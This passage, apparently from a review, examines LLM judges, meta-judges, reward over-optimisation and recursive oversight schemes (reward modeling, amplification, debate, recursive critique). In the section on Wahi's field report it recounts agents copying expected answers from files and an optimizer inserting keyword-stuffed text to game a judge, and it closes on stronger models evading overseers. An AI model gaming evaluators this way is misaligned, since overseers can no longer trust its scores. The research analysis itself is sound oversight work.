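*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* reverses the arrangement by training the model that writes the criteria and freezing the judge. Training rewards that model when its criteria lead the judge to rank a pair of answers correctly. According to the paper, a frozen judge with only 0.6 billion parameters can then provide a useful training signal, so better criteria can sometimes make it unnecessary to improve the judge.

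### Three ways to choose a judge's training pairs

Self-Rationalization (Trivedi et al., 2024) trains a judge on pairs of its own judgments. The judge writes several judgments of the same answer, each with reasons and a score, and DPO then trains it to favour one over another. According to Silva and colleagues, the preferred judgment can be chosen by comparing scores with the known score, by a meta-judge's ranking or by majority vote.

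A known score separates right verdicts from wrong ones but can't rank two judgments that give the same score for different reasons. A meta-judge can rank them, though it may get the ranking wrong. A majority vote rewards the judge's most common verdict, so if six of ten judgments wrongly give the dry-air answer a 5, it trains the judge to repeat that mistake.

Silva and colleagues report that the method's written reasons won 62 percent of comparisons and that the judge outperformed larger models trained in other ways. These results support training a judge on its own judgments, but a single win rate doesn't show whether pairs chosen by a meta-judge work as well as pairs chosen using known scores.

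### Filtering judgments without training a judge

Other systems use a meta-judge only to decide which judgments to trust. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* tested a panel of models on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs with objectively correct labels. GPT-4o mini judged 350 pairs. Each panel member then scored the judgments from 1 to 5 on seven weighted criteria, including accuracy, logic and completeness. The method kept only judgments that scored above 4.5.

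The measure is precision, the share of the remaining judgments that are correct. It was 61.71 percent before filtering and 68.89 percent when GPT-4o mini filtered its own judgments with a one-sentence instruction. When GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet filtered by majority vote, precision reached 77.26 percent. The paper's claimed improvements of 15.55 points over raw judgments and 8.37 points over a single meta-judge are the differences between these figures.

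With two voters, a majority requires both, so the panel was stricter than either model alone. A stricter panel can raise precision simply by leaving out more doubtful cases, and the paper doesn't report how many judgments remained. For the 154 questions about factual knowledge, however, the reported precision of 79.07 percent is possible only if 34 of 43 or 68 of 86 remaining judgments were correct. The panel therefore threw out at least 68 of the 154 judgments, including at least 28 of the 96 correct ones.

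The overall precision figures match an average over the four subject areas, weighted by the original number of questions in each, so they don't reflect how many judgments survived in each area. The researchers also picked the two panel members for their results on the same dataset, so the panel might do less well on new cases.

A separate meta-judge helped most when the original judge was weak. Llama 3.1 8B's judgments had a precision of 50.29 percent, which rose to 51.76 percent when the same model filtered them and to 67.77 percent when GPT-4o did. But a stronger model isn't always a better filter. On GPT-4o mini's judgments, with the same short set of criteria, GPT-4o reached 65.68 percent and GPT-4o mini reached 68.65 percent. Letting the panel members read each other's assessments gave 72.58 percent, less than independent voting, and adding a model to summarise the discussion reduced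 precision to 65.38 percent.

DeepSeek-GRM, a judge from April 2025, judges the same answers several times, and a meta reward model selects which of these judgments count in the vote. Every case still gets a verdict, whereas the JudgeBench panel leaves some cases without one. Silva and colleagues report only a modest reduction in position bias for the meta-judge that picks or writes a final verdict from a pool of judgments.

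A meta-judge that filters verdicts well would not necessarily train a better judge. A user who needs only a few reliable verdicts can discard many correct ones, but a judge trained only on the remaining verdicts would see few of the hard cases where the panel disagreed, and these may be the cases it most needs to learn from. The judge could also adapt to the panel's preferences during training. The test couldn't show this, because its 350 judgments were written before any filtering.

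### Did anyone have to improve the meta-judge?

None of these systems has a meta-meta-judge. The table shows what each one relies on instead.

| System | What the meta-judge does | Does it change? | What takes the place of a further level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Trains a proof verifier | Yes, through merging with the verifier | Expert scores and grades, later repeated automatic checks |
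| Kong and colleagues | Trains a proof verifier | No | Expert annotations, plus other models' checks of repaired proofs |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | Trains a judge of answer pairs | Tested both ways | Known verdicts and human critiques |
| Kim and colleagues | Rewrites the marking scheme | No | Many scored answers at once, and reference solutions if available |
| *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* | Discards doubtful judgments | No | A second model that must agree |

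Shao and colleagues changed their meta-verifier but didn't compare it with a frozen one, so their results can't show that the change was necessary. The comparison with the meta reward model is the only one here that tests this, and in it updating helped but wasn't required for the judge to improve. The frozen 27-billion-parameter checker in *RECURSE* also suggests that updating isn't required, since it raised its judge's accuracy by 12 points on prompts like those in training.

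These two results are the clearest evidence that a fixed meta-judge can train a better judge. The second is more surprising because its rewards used no ground truth. In the other training systems that grade a judge's reasons, human labels either restrict what the meta-judge can reward or guide what it looks for. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* tries to do without both an outside judge and ground truth. Several copies of one model criticise each other's solutions, and a critique earns a reward if it helps another copy improve its solution. The paper reports steady gains over self-rewarding methods, but with no outside check, the same group of copies must decide whether a solution has improved.

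## Why a fixed meta-judge may not keep a fixed accuracy

The arithmetic showing that a judge can overtake its meta-judge assumes that the meta-judge's accuracy on each kind of case stays constant. Freezing the meta-judge's weights doesn't ensure this, because the meta-judge compares judgments written by the judge, and training changes what the judge writes. The strongest remaining version of the regress objection is therefore that a judge can start learning from a meta-judge that never improves, but the meta-judge may have to change just to stay as accurate as it was.

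A frozen meta-judge can lose accuracy because training favours judgments that exploit its mistakes, because the judgments become too similar in quality to tell apart, or because they stop resembling the ones it was tested on. Most of the evidence concerns evaluators of answers, so applying it to meta-judges is an inference.

### Training selects for the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose a frozen meta-judge favors jargon. It picks the better of two judgments 30 percent of the time when the worse one contains more jargon, and 85 percent of the time otherwise. If the first kind of pair initially makes up 5 percent of the total, the meta-judge is right about 82 percent of the time. But DPO makes jargon more common each time a judgment with more jargon wins. Once these pairs make up 60 percent of the total, the meta-judge is right only 52 percent of the time, even though its weights haven't changed.

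Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as ground truth. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then froze each small model and either selected answers that it scored highly or trained another model to produce them. As they did more of this, the small model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell.

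They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the actor's outputs have moved from where they started. In best-of-n sampling, the actor writes n answers and the small model picks one. The gain in true quality, as scored by the large model, then followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and with reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

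Here α describes the initial gains and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces them. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

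Random error in the evaluator can't explain the fall. If the small model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of score would still bring half a point of quality on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the small model learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout its training data, but that stops being true at extreme lengths. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

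Actors with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance, so the more capable actor didn't exploit the evaluator sooner. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and warned that the curves might stop holding once models can manipulate an evaluator deliberately.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits the family of methods that includes DPO. Correcting for length didn't fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

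In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far one can optimise against an evaluator that learned from M comparisons. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K much beyond log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The achievable gain therefore grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by 41 percent.

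They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as ground truth and evaluators trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest evaluator, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain and log M 99.0 percent, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two there. It does rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The law doesn't give a training budget for a meta-judge that is a prompted language model, because what that model has learned can't be described by a number of comparisons. But it suggests that a frozen meta-judge can support only a limited amount of judge training.

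### Better judgments are harder to tell apart

A meta-judge can also lose accuracy when nothing exploits it. Suppose it estimates each judgment's quality with an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, and picks the judgment with the higher estimate. The table shows how often it is right when the shorter judgment is better, first without any bias and then with a constant bias of half a point towards the longer one.

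| True difference in quality | No bias | Half-point bias towards the worse judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 92% | 86% |
| 1 point | 76% | 64% |
| 0.5 points | 64% | 50% |
| 0.2 points | 56% | 42% |

Without bias, accuracy falls towards 50 percent but never below it, so learning slows but doesn't reverse. The judge needs about 56 times as many comparisons at a difference of 0.2 points as at 2 points. With the bias, the meta-judge goes from mostly right to mostly wrong on these pairs, even though the bias never grows. A bias that did little harm while the judge was making large mistakes can therefore make the judge worse once those mistakes are gone.

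*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in popular automatic evaluators. It compared their rankings of language models with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous answers, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree and disagree equally often. For the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, τ was 0.869 over all models. It fell to 0.730 for pairs less than 10 points apart on AlpacaEval, 0.517 for those less than 5 points apart, and 0.196 for those less than 2 points apart. Ignoring ties, the evaluator agreed with Chatbot Arena on the order of about 93 percent of all pairs but only 60 percent of the closest ones.

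Researchers often report improvements of about 2 points on this test. Meta-Rewarding's leads over its baseline in rounds 1 and 3 were smaller still.

The decline is partly unavoidable, because users' votes are also a less certain guide when two models are nearly equal. Xu and colleagues compared whole models across hundreds of prompts, whereas a meta-judge compares two single judgments. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) looked at individual answers and found about 200 percent more inconsistency when candidates were closer in quality. This held for every judge tested.

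Developers can delay the problem by pairing judgments whose ratings are far apart, as Wu and colleagues did when they paired the highest-rated of eleven judgments with the lowest-rated. But if all eleven are nearly equal in quality, the ranking mostly reflects the meta-judge's errors.

### A test result can expire

Suppose an untrained judge writes 400 pairs of judgments, people mark the better one in each pair, and a frozen meta-judge agrees with them 82 percent of the time. If the developers repeat the test after several rounds of judge training, they will get about 82 percent again, because neither the meta-judge nor the pairs have changed. But the meta-judge's accuracy on the judge's new output might have fallen to 52 percent.

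Dietz argues that testing a judge of search systems against human assessments validates it only for systems like those in the test, and that any wider use is an extrapolation. One of her conditions for a valid test is that the system doesn't share a model family, prompts or training signals with its evaluator. In her extreme example, a test counts the top 20 results of one search method as the relevant documents, so that method gets a perfect score however bad it is.

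Training a judge on a meta-judge's verdicts violates the condition about training signals by design. Dietz also expects that a judge will no longer be able to distinguish good systems from the best ones when they all pass every check it can make. Her short position paper reports no new experiments, but it explains why an old accuracy figure is weak evidence of a meta-judge's current accuracy if its judge has since changed.

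### Eleven failures in working systems

The most detailed recent account of optimisation against language-model judges is a field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026). It describes several months of running loops in which one model rewrites another model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Nine of the ten test suites covered legal and commercial documents and one covered code quality, with 9 to 100 cases in each suite.

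The system divides the work among four roles. A critic diagnoses failures, an optimizer drafts a small change to the instructions, and a "Teacher" grades the draft. Only an orchestrator can run tests and apply changes. All four roles use models from a single family.

Wahi lists eleven failures, caused by biased judges, faulty scoring programs, wrong labels and reward hacking. In one case, an optimizer deleted correct tax rules from an agent's instructions because a wrong label had made the rules look like errors. In another, agents with access to files found the expected answers and copied them. They scored 100 percent on a suite where the same agent scored 68.1 percent without file access. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output the expected text exactly. This comes close to the deliberate manipulation that Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to attempt.

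In the clearest example of selection for a judge's mistakes, the judge checked whether an agent's reasons for flagging a contract clause matched a human reviewer's, and it gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer added an instruction for the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those keywords. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses.

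Wahi doesn't report how many cases these percentages cover. The suites that score reasons have fewer than 20 cases each, and no single number of cases below 20 can produce both percentages, so they must either pool several suites or come from different numbers of cases. The mechanism behind the jump is clear, but its size is uncertain.

Wahi then tried to improve a judge by rewriting its instructions. The judge scored 54 code repositories from 1 to 5, and the table shows how often its score matched the reference score exactly.

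| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks before the verdict | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for similar leaks in interface code | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
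| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that better criteria didn't help but changing the order of the output did. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because round 6 beat the original judge by only three repositories in a single run. The reference scores are also less reliable than expert labels would be, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories and a model tuned to match them scored the other 39. Wahi acknowledges this weakness.

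The judge had reached 80 percent agreement on the 15 repositories used to tune its instructions. That leaves about 41 percent agreement on the other repositories. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, though differences between human and model labels could also have contributed.

Wahi took the final decision away from the judge instead of relying on a better one. A proposed change must pass mechanical checks that no model can overrule. These checks limit the number of edits and examples, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format still works. The Teacher must then approve the change, and the orchestrator reverses it if the measured pass rate falls. Agents run without file access, and the optimizer has no access to the held-out test cases. Some suites also contain a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score reveals a leak.

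In roughly fifty iterations, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. The Teacher had approved six that then lowered the pass rate, one of them from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The Teacher is itself a language-model judge, and Wahi warns that the optimizer may learn what it accepts through repeated attempts.

The safeguards also leave a gap when a judge supplies the pass rate. A passage stuffed with keywords that the judge rewards could pass every mechanical check and raise the score on held-out cases too, leaving only the Teacher to catch it.

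### How far the evidence carries to meta-judges

A judge learns from a meta-judge much as an actor learns from a judge, so similar failures are likely. Wahi points out that the Teacher reads text written to persuade it, which is nearly the worst case for an evaluator. A meta-judge also reads such text, since a written judgment is an argument for a score. But known verdicts can limit what a judge gains from persuasive reasons, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, and judge training has often been short.

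*RECURSE* provides the closest direct evidence. When a frozen copy of the starting model was the checker, the judge improved on HealthBench at first but ended training below its starting level. That looks like over-optimisation, but the other three tests showed no comparable fall. Liu and colleagues also tried updating the checker, but its accuracy fell late in training.

### Does maintenance restart the regress?

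The simplest response to these problems is to stop early or to train the judge for only a few rounds. A frozen evaluator can still improve a model substantially in that time. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.22 to 13.64 in 200 training steps with itself as the judge, and to 17.89 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. A separate, fixed model graded all the results. But the experiment doesn't show what would have happened after 200 steps.

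Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence worked like early stopping. It halted the actor sooner but didn't improve the quality reached at a given divergence. Choosing when to stop still requires information from outside the evaluator, because the evaluator's score keeps rising after true quality has peaked.

Developers can get this information by refreshing the test set. After each round, people would mark the better judgment in a new sample of pairs from the current judge. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 80 percent, the margin of error is about 4 points. A judge gets worse wherever its meta-judge does worse than chance, which a single average can hide, so developers would need a sample of that size for each kind of case they worry about. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that people were also inconsistent on complex tasks, so human labels have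 limits.

If the measured accuracy falls too far, the developers can retrain the meta-judge and freeze it again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of such retraining for reward models. If a new reward model, trained on fresh labels, takes over at the start of each of k equal stages, the final gain is

$$d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

For a fixed total distance d, each added stage of retraining helps less, so going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. But the formula also implies that every stage can contribute the same peak gain, so a judge that must keep improving indefinitely would need endless retraining. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage. Gao and colleagues didn't test the formula, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

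Endless retraining differs from an endless chain of judges because it updates the same meta-judge each time, using new labels that can come from people or known answers. The judge can keep learning between retrainings, so its dependence on them is not vicious. A developer who wants a limited improvement may need to retrain the meta-judge only a few times, or not at all.

The regress returns if another model supplies the labels for retraining, because that model's accuracy can also fall. A few hundred new examples might fix a weakness for jargon, but narrowing differences are harder to handle. To stay 80 percent accurate on ever closer pairs, a meta-judge must learn to detect smaller differences, which is improvement in the ordinary sense. The people who label those pairs face the same difficulty, as did the experts who labelled proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2. Maintenance stays manageable only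 if checking the meta-judge remains easier than the judge's own task.

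## Recursive supervision and whether each level is easier than the last

Recursive supervision allows further levels of evaluators and relies on each level having an easier task than the last. Researchers proposed the best-known versions in 2018, before language models could serve as general-purpose judges.

### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, wanted to train agents for tasks whose results a person can't assess unaided. They proposed repeating the reward modeling used in RLHF, with each trained agent helping a person to evaluate the next:

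1. A person trains a first agent on a task simple enough to evaluate alone.
2. That agent helps the person evaluate the work of a second agent, for instance by summarising it or checking one aspect.
3. The person decides what feedback to give, and this feedback trains the second agent.
4. The second agent helps the person evaluate a third, and so on.

One of their examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading and assessing every draft would take a person far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. The person delegates parts of the evaluation but still chooses which parts to delegate and turns the helpers' reports into feedback.

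That choice matters because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the agent it helps train.

The scheme assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues make an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, because the only way to know whether "yes" is correct may be to answer the question. They add that the assumption usually holds again if the answer must come with an explanation.

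A judge's bare score falls under this exception, because a meta-judge can check it only by grading the answer again. So under the premise, a meta-judge's task is easier than the judge's only to the extent that the judge's reasons are informative.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, delegate questions instead of evaluations. A person given a hard question asks copies of the model helpful subquestions, one at a time, and combines the results into an answer. The model then learns to give that answer directly. In the next round, its copies can handle harder subquestions, so the person and the copies together can answer harder questions.

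The model learns what a good answer is only from the person, who decides what to ask and how to interpret the replies. A second model learns to imitate these decisions to save the person's time.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, a fixed rule shuffles up to 64 items, and the model must predict where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find its position after 32 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 16, and then where an item in that position goes after another 16. The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly slower than a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

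The experiment's conditions were very favourable. A program with a suitable method for each task stood in for the person, and its lowest-level questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, received correct answers, so the chain ended in ground truth. The results show that this kind of training can be stable, but not that people can break up real problems in the same way. Accuracy also fell slightly with each further level, because one correct answer depended on several correct subanswers.

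In both schemes, the evaluator of a new agent relies on helpers that already work, and the first helper relies only on a person. This avoids a vicious regress in which every level depends on the next. But it works only if the steps between levels are small enough and the person can do the work left to them.

### Debate before a fixed judge

Debate keeps a single judge and changes what the judge sees. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins with a regress. A flaw in an answer may be too subtle for a person to notice, so a model should point it out. But that criticism may also be flawed, and so may any criticism of it.

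The proposed solution is to have two agents debate. Each agent states its answer, they take turns making short statements, and a judge picks one winner. For example, if one agent blames dry air for stale bread, the other can reply that bread also goes stale in a bag that lets no water out. A judge who has never heard of starch can see that this counts against dry air. The debate ends when neither agent has a reply that would change the judge's mind, or when it reaches a set limit.

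Irving and colleagues rest the method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support it with a result from complexity theory about a judge that works in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one agent supplies an answer for it to check, it can solve those in NP. With a debate, it can solve those in PSPACE, which contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solution takes. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

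For example, suppose one agent states how many primes there are among the first million or so whole numbers. It must also state how many are in the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The agents split that half in the same way, and after about twenty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some subtraction along the way and then check whether that number is prime.

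The theorem assumes optimal play: both agents always make the best possible move, however much computation this takes. In the prime example, the opponent has to know which half contains the false count. The theorem also assumes a judge that is suited to the problem and, though slow, makes no mistakes in the final check. The result therefore does not cover a judge with a systematic error, such as a tendency to favor fluent explanations.

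Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a fallible judge, a model that classified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two agents that could see the whole digit then took turns revealing pixels to support different labels. With its weights unchanged, the judge sided with the honest agent on 88.9 percent of the digits. That figure fell to 74.4 percent when the dishonest agent didn't have to commit to one false label in advance. The experiment shows that a fixed judge can do much better with well-chosen evidence, but the dishonest agent could only reveal real pixels. In a written debate, agents can also make false statements.

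### Later work on debate

Much of the later theory tries to relax the assumption of unlimited computation, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also points out before proposing single-agent protocols. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest agent needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgments stays constant however large the problem is. Their results extend to human judgments that vary at random, but repetition can remove that kind of error anyway.

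A harder case is the obfuscated argument, in which one agent splits a problem into many parts and gets exactly one wrong, but neither it nor its opponent can feasibly find out which. The opponent may suspect a mistake but can't point to it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the opponent estimate how probable each part is instead of finding the wrong one.

According to Li and Brown-Cohen's *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the best earlier debate protocol works for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions, roughly those in which small errors about the parts don't overturn the overall answer. Their own protocol covers the same problems and makes honesty the best strategy for each agent, whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol for these problems can do better if it treats human judgment as a black box. *Debate is efficient with your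 time* (2026) shows that a judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of a debate, and that this part grows with the logarithm of the question's length. None of these results establishes that a given real problem has a stable decomposition.

Experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge. In earlier studies, debate could beat consultancy when the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters could quote. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge mostly lacks ability rather than information, as judges of written answers often do.

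### Is it easier to criticise a critique?

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests the premise most directly. It proposes that criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer, and so on at every further level. Its example is a long mathematical proof, which is hard to review from scratch. A critique of the proof is easier to review because it has already picked out the steps that matter.

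In their procedure, two people each answer a multiple-choice question and write down their reasons. A critic reads both answers, explains what is right or wrong with them and gives their own answer. At the second level, someone reads two such critiques along with the original answers and also answers the question. At the third level, someone does the same with two second-level critiques and everything below them.

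Higher levels take more work, so Wen and colleagues compare them with majority votes that take about the same effort. They count each answer or critique as one unit. A second-level critique takes five units (two answers, two critiques and itself). A vote among five answers also takes five units, as does a vote among three critiques of the same two answers.

The 32 participants all had bachelor's degrees, and each task contained 64 questions. The table shows how often participants were right at each level. The last column shows how often the best majority vote was right when it took the same effort as a second-level critique.

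| Task | Answer | Critique | Second-level critique | Best vote for the same effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rises at every level, but most of the rise comes from the first critique. The second level beats the best vote by between zero and four points, and four points is fewer than three questions out of 64. In two of the tasks, participants went on to a third level. They reached 67.2 percent in English reading, compared with 63.3 percent for the best vote of equal effort, and 93.8 percent in mathematics, compared with 91.2. With so few questions, these leads could easily be due to chance.

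Wen and colleagues also compare each critique with a simple vote among the judgments the critic had read. The critiques clearly win. At the second level in mathematics, for example, they reach 90.6 percent against 81.3 percent for the vote. But this is a weak test, because a vote between two answers picks at random when they disagree and so can't beat a single answer on average. The comparison with votes of equal effort is more informative, and it shows almost no advantage for the critiques.

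The times and confidence ratings support the premise more clearly. In English reading, the average time per person fell from 18.4 minutes for an answer to 17.0, 15.8 and 14.2 minutes at the next three levels. Confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.1 to 3.3, 3.5 and 3.8. In Chinese reading, time fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3 at the second level. In mathematics, however, time hardly changed, from 14.6 minutes to 15.5 at the second level and 14.1 at the third. People may also work faster and feel surer simply because others have already answered the question.

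The experiment also doesn't quite measure what the premise claims. A person at the second level sees the question, both answers and both critiques, and is scored on whether they answer the question correctly, not on whether they pick the better critique. Someone who ignored the critiques and solved the problem afresh would score just as well. The rise in accuracy shows that more material helps, but not that each level poses an easier task.

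### Where the gains stop

Wen and colleagues then had people evaluate the work of Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, on questions where the models did better than the people. The team left out questions that a model always or never got right. The models wrote all the answers and critiques, and people did only the top-level evaluation.

| Task and model | Person alone | Critique of AI answers | Second level | Third level |
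|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The largest gain is again at the first level, and much of it probably comes from reading the answers of a better solver. In English with the 72B model, people's accuracy rose from 34.4 to 67.2 percent, but the model's own answers were already right 65.6 percent of the time. The third level lowered accuracy in three of the four settings and raised it in the fourth, where the second level had lowered it. These changes amount to one to five questions, so they don't prove that the third level does harm, but they give little support to the claim that each level makes oversight easier. This part of the study also includes no votes of equal effort.

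Time and confidence level off as well. In mathematics with the 7B model, the third level took 16.6 minutes, down from 23.9 at the second, but confidence and accuracy both fell slightly. With the 72B model, the third level took longer than the second, and people were again less confident and less accurate.

When models did the whole job themselves, further levels added even less. Across all questions, critiques at any level mostly failed to improve on the models' first answers. Wen and colleagues separately examined hard questions, which a model got right at least once but less than 70 percent of the time. On the hard mathematics questions, Gemma2 9B's accuracy rose from 22.8 percent for first answers to 26.1 percent with the first critique, then to 26.9 and 27.3 percent at the next two levels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its accuracy rose from 24.7 to 40.0 percent with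 the first critique, then was 34.7 and 37.3 percent at the next two levels. Because these questions were selected for poor answers, some improvement was likely on any new attempt.

The most informative results compare how a critic did when it received two right inputs, two wrong ones or one of each. The table gives the share of critiques that reached the right answer.

| Inputs and model | Critique | Second level | Third level |
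|---|---|---|---|
| Both right, Gemma2 9B | 64.3% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Both right, Qwen2.5 14B | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| One right, Gemma2 9B | 42.3% | 46.5% | 51.1% |
| One right, Qwen2.5 14B | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong, Gemma2 9B | 13.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Both wrong, Qwen2.5 14B | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

When the inputs disagreed, the models did about as well as choosing between them at random. When both inputs were wrong, the models almost never found the right answer, and Gemma's chances got worse at each level. Both models are small and date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better. But the pattern is what we would expect if the upper levels mostly followed the inputs and did little checking.

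### When checking means solving the problem again

A critique makes the next level's work easier when it points to something specific. If a judge claims that step 12 of a proof divides by zero, the meta-judge only has to check that step. But if the judge claims that the proof is correct, the meta-judge has to go through every step again.

As in DeepSeekMath-V2, further levels should therefore be better at catching false alarms than at catching missed faults. This is a serious limitation for judges of open-ended answers, because leniency towards fluent mistakes mostly consists of missing faults. A judgment that gives the dry-air answer a 5 for clarity contains no false claim about clarity, so the meta-judge has to ask why bread goes stale to see what the judgment missed. Debate is meant to solve this by giving an opponent a reason to look for the fault, but the opponent still has to be able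 to find it.

Going up a level can even make the task harder. Someone at the third level of Wen and colleagues' procedure has to consider two answers, two critiques and two second-level critiques. These also become harder to tell apart as they improve.

### Ninety percent at every level

Adding a meta-judge may not improve the final verdicts, even if it is very accurate. Suppose a judge decides whether an answer is correct and is right 90 percent of the time. A meta-judge then decides whether that verdict is correct, and it is also right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the judge was right. If we reverse every verdict the meta-judge rejects, the final verdicts are still right 90 percent of the time.

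The final verdict is right if the judge is right and the meta-judge agrees (0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time), or if the judge is wrong and the meta-judge reverses the verdict (0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent). The total is 90 percent, the same as before. Adding a third or tenth level leaves it at 90 percent too, because only the last level's accuracy affects the result.

Other arrangements give very different results. Accuracy falls with each added level if the outcome is good only when *every* level gets its part right, but it rises if the evaluators all answer the original question independently and the majority decides.

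| Evaluators, each right 90% of the time | Every level must be right | Last level decides | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 90.0% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 90.0% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 47.8% | 90.0% | 99.7% |

The second column fits schemes in which errors build up. In amplification, a question might split into two subquestions, each of which splits into two more, making seven steps in all. If a mistake in any step spoils the result, 90 percent accuracy at each step gives a right answer less than half the time. The last column holds only if errors are independent.

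The premise that each level is easier than the last implies that accuracy rises with each level. If the judge is right 90 percent of the time and the meta-judge 98 percent, letting the meta-judge decide raises accuracy from 90 to 98 percent. A majority vote of three such judges would come close to that without a meta-judge if their errors were independent, but if they all make the same errors, only the more accurate meta-judge helps.

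### How many steps of oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) worked out the best number of levels for nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger model that might try to evade it. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of one that is stronger still. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

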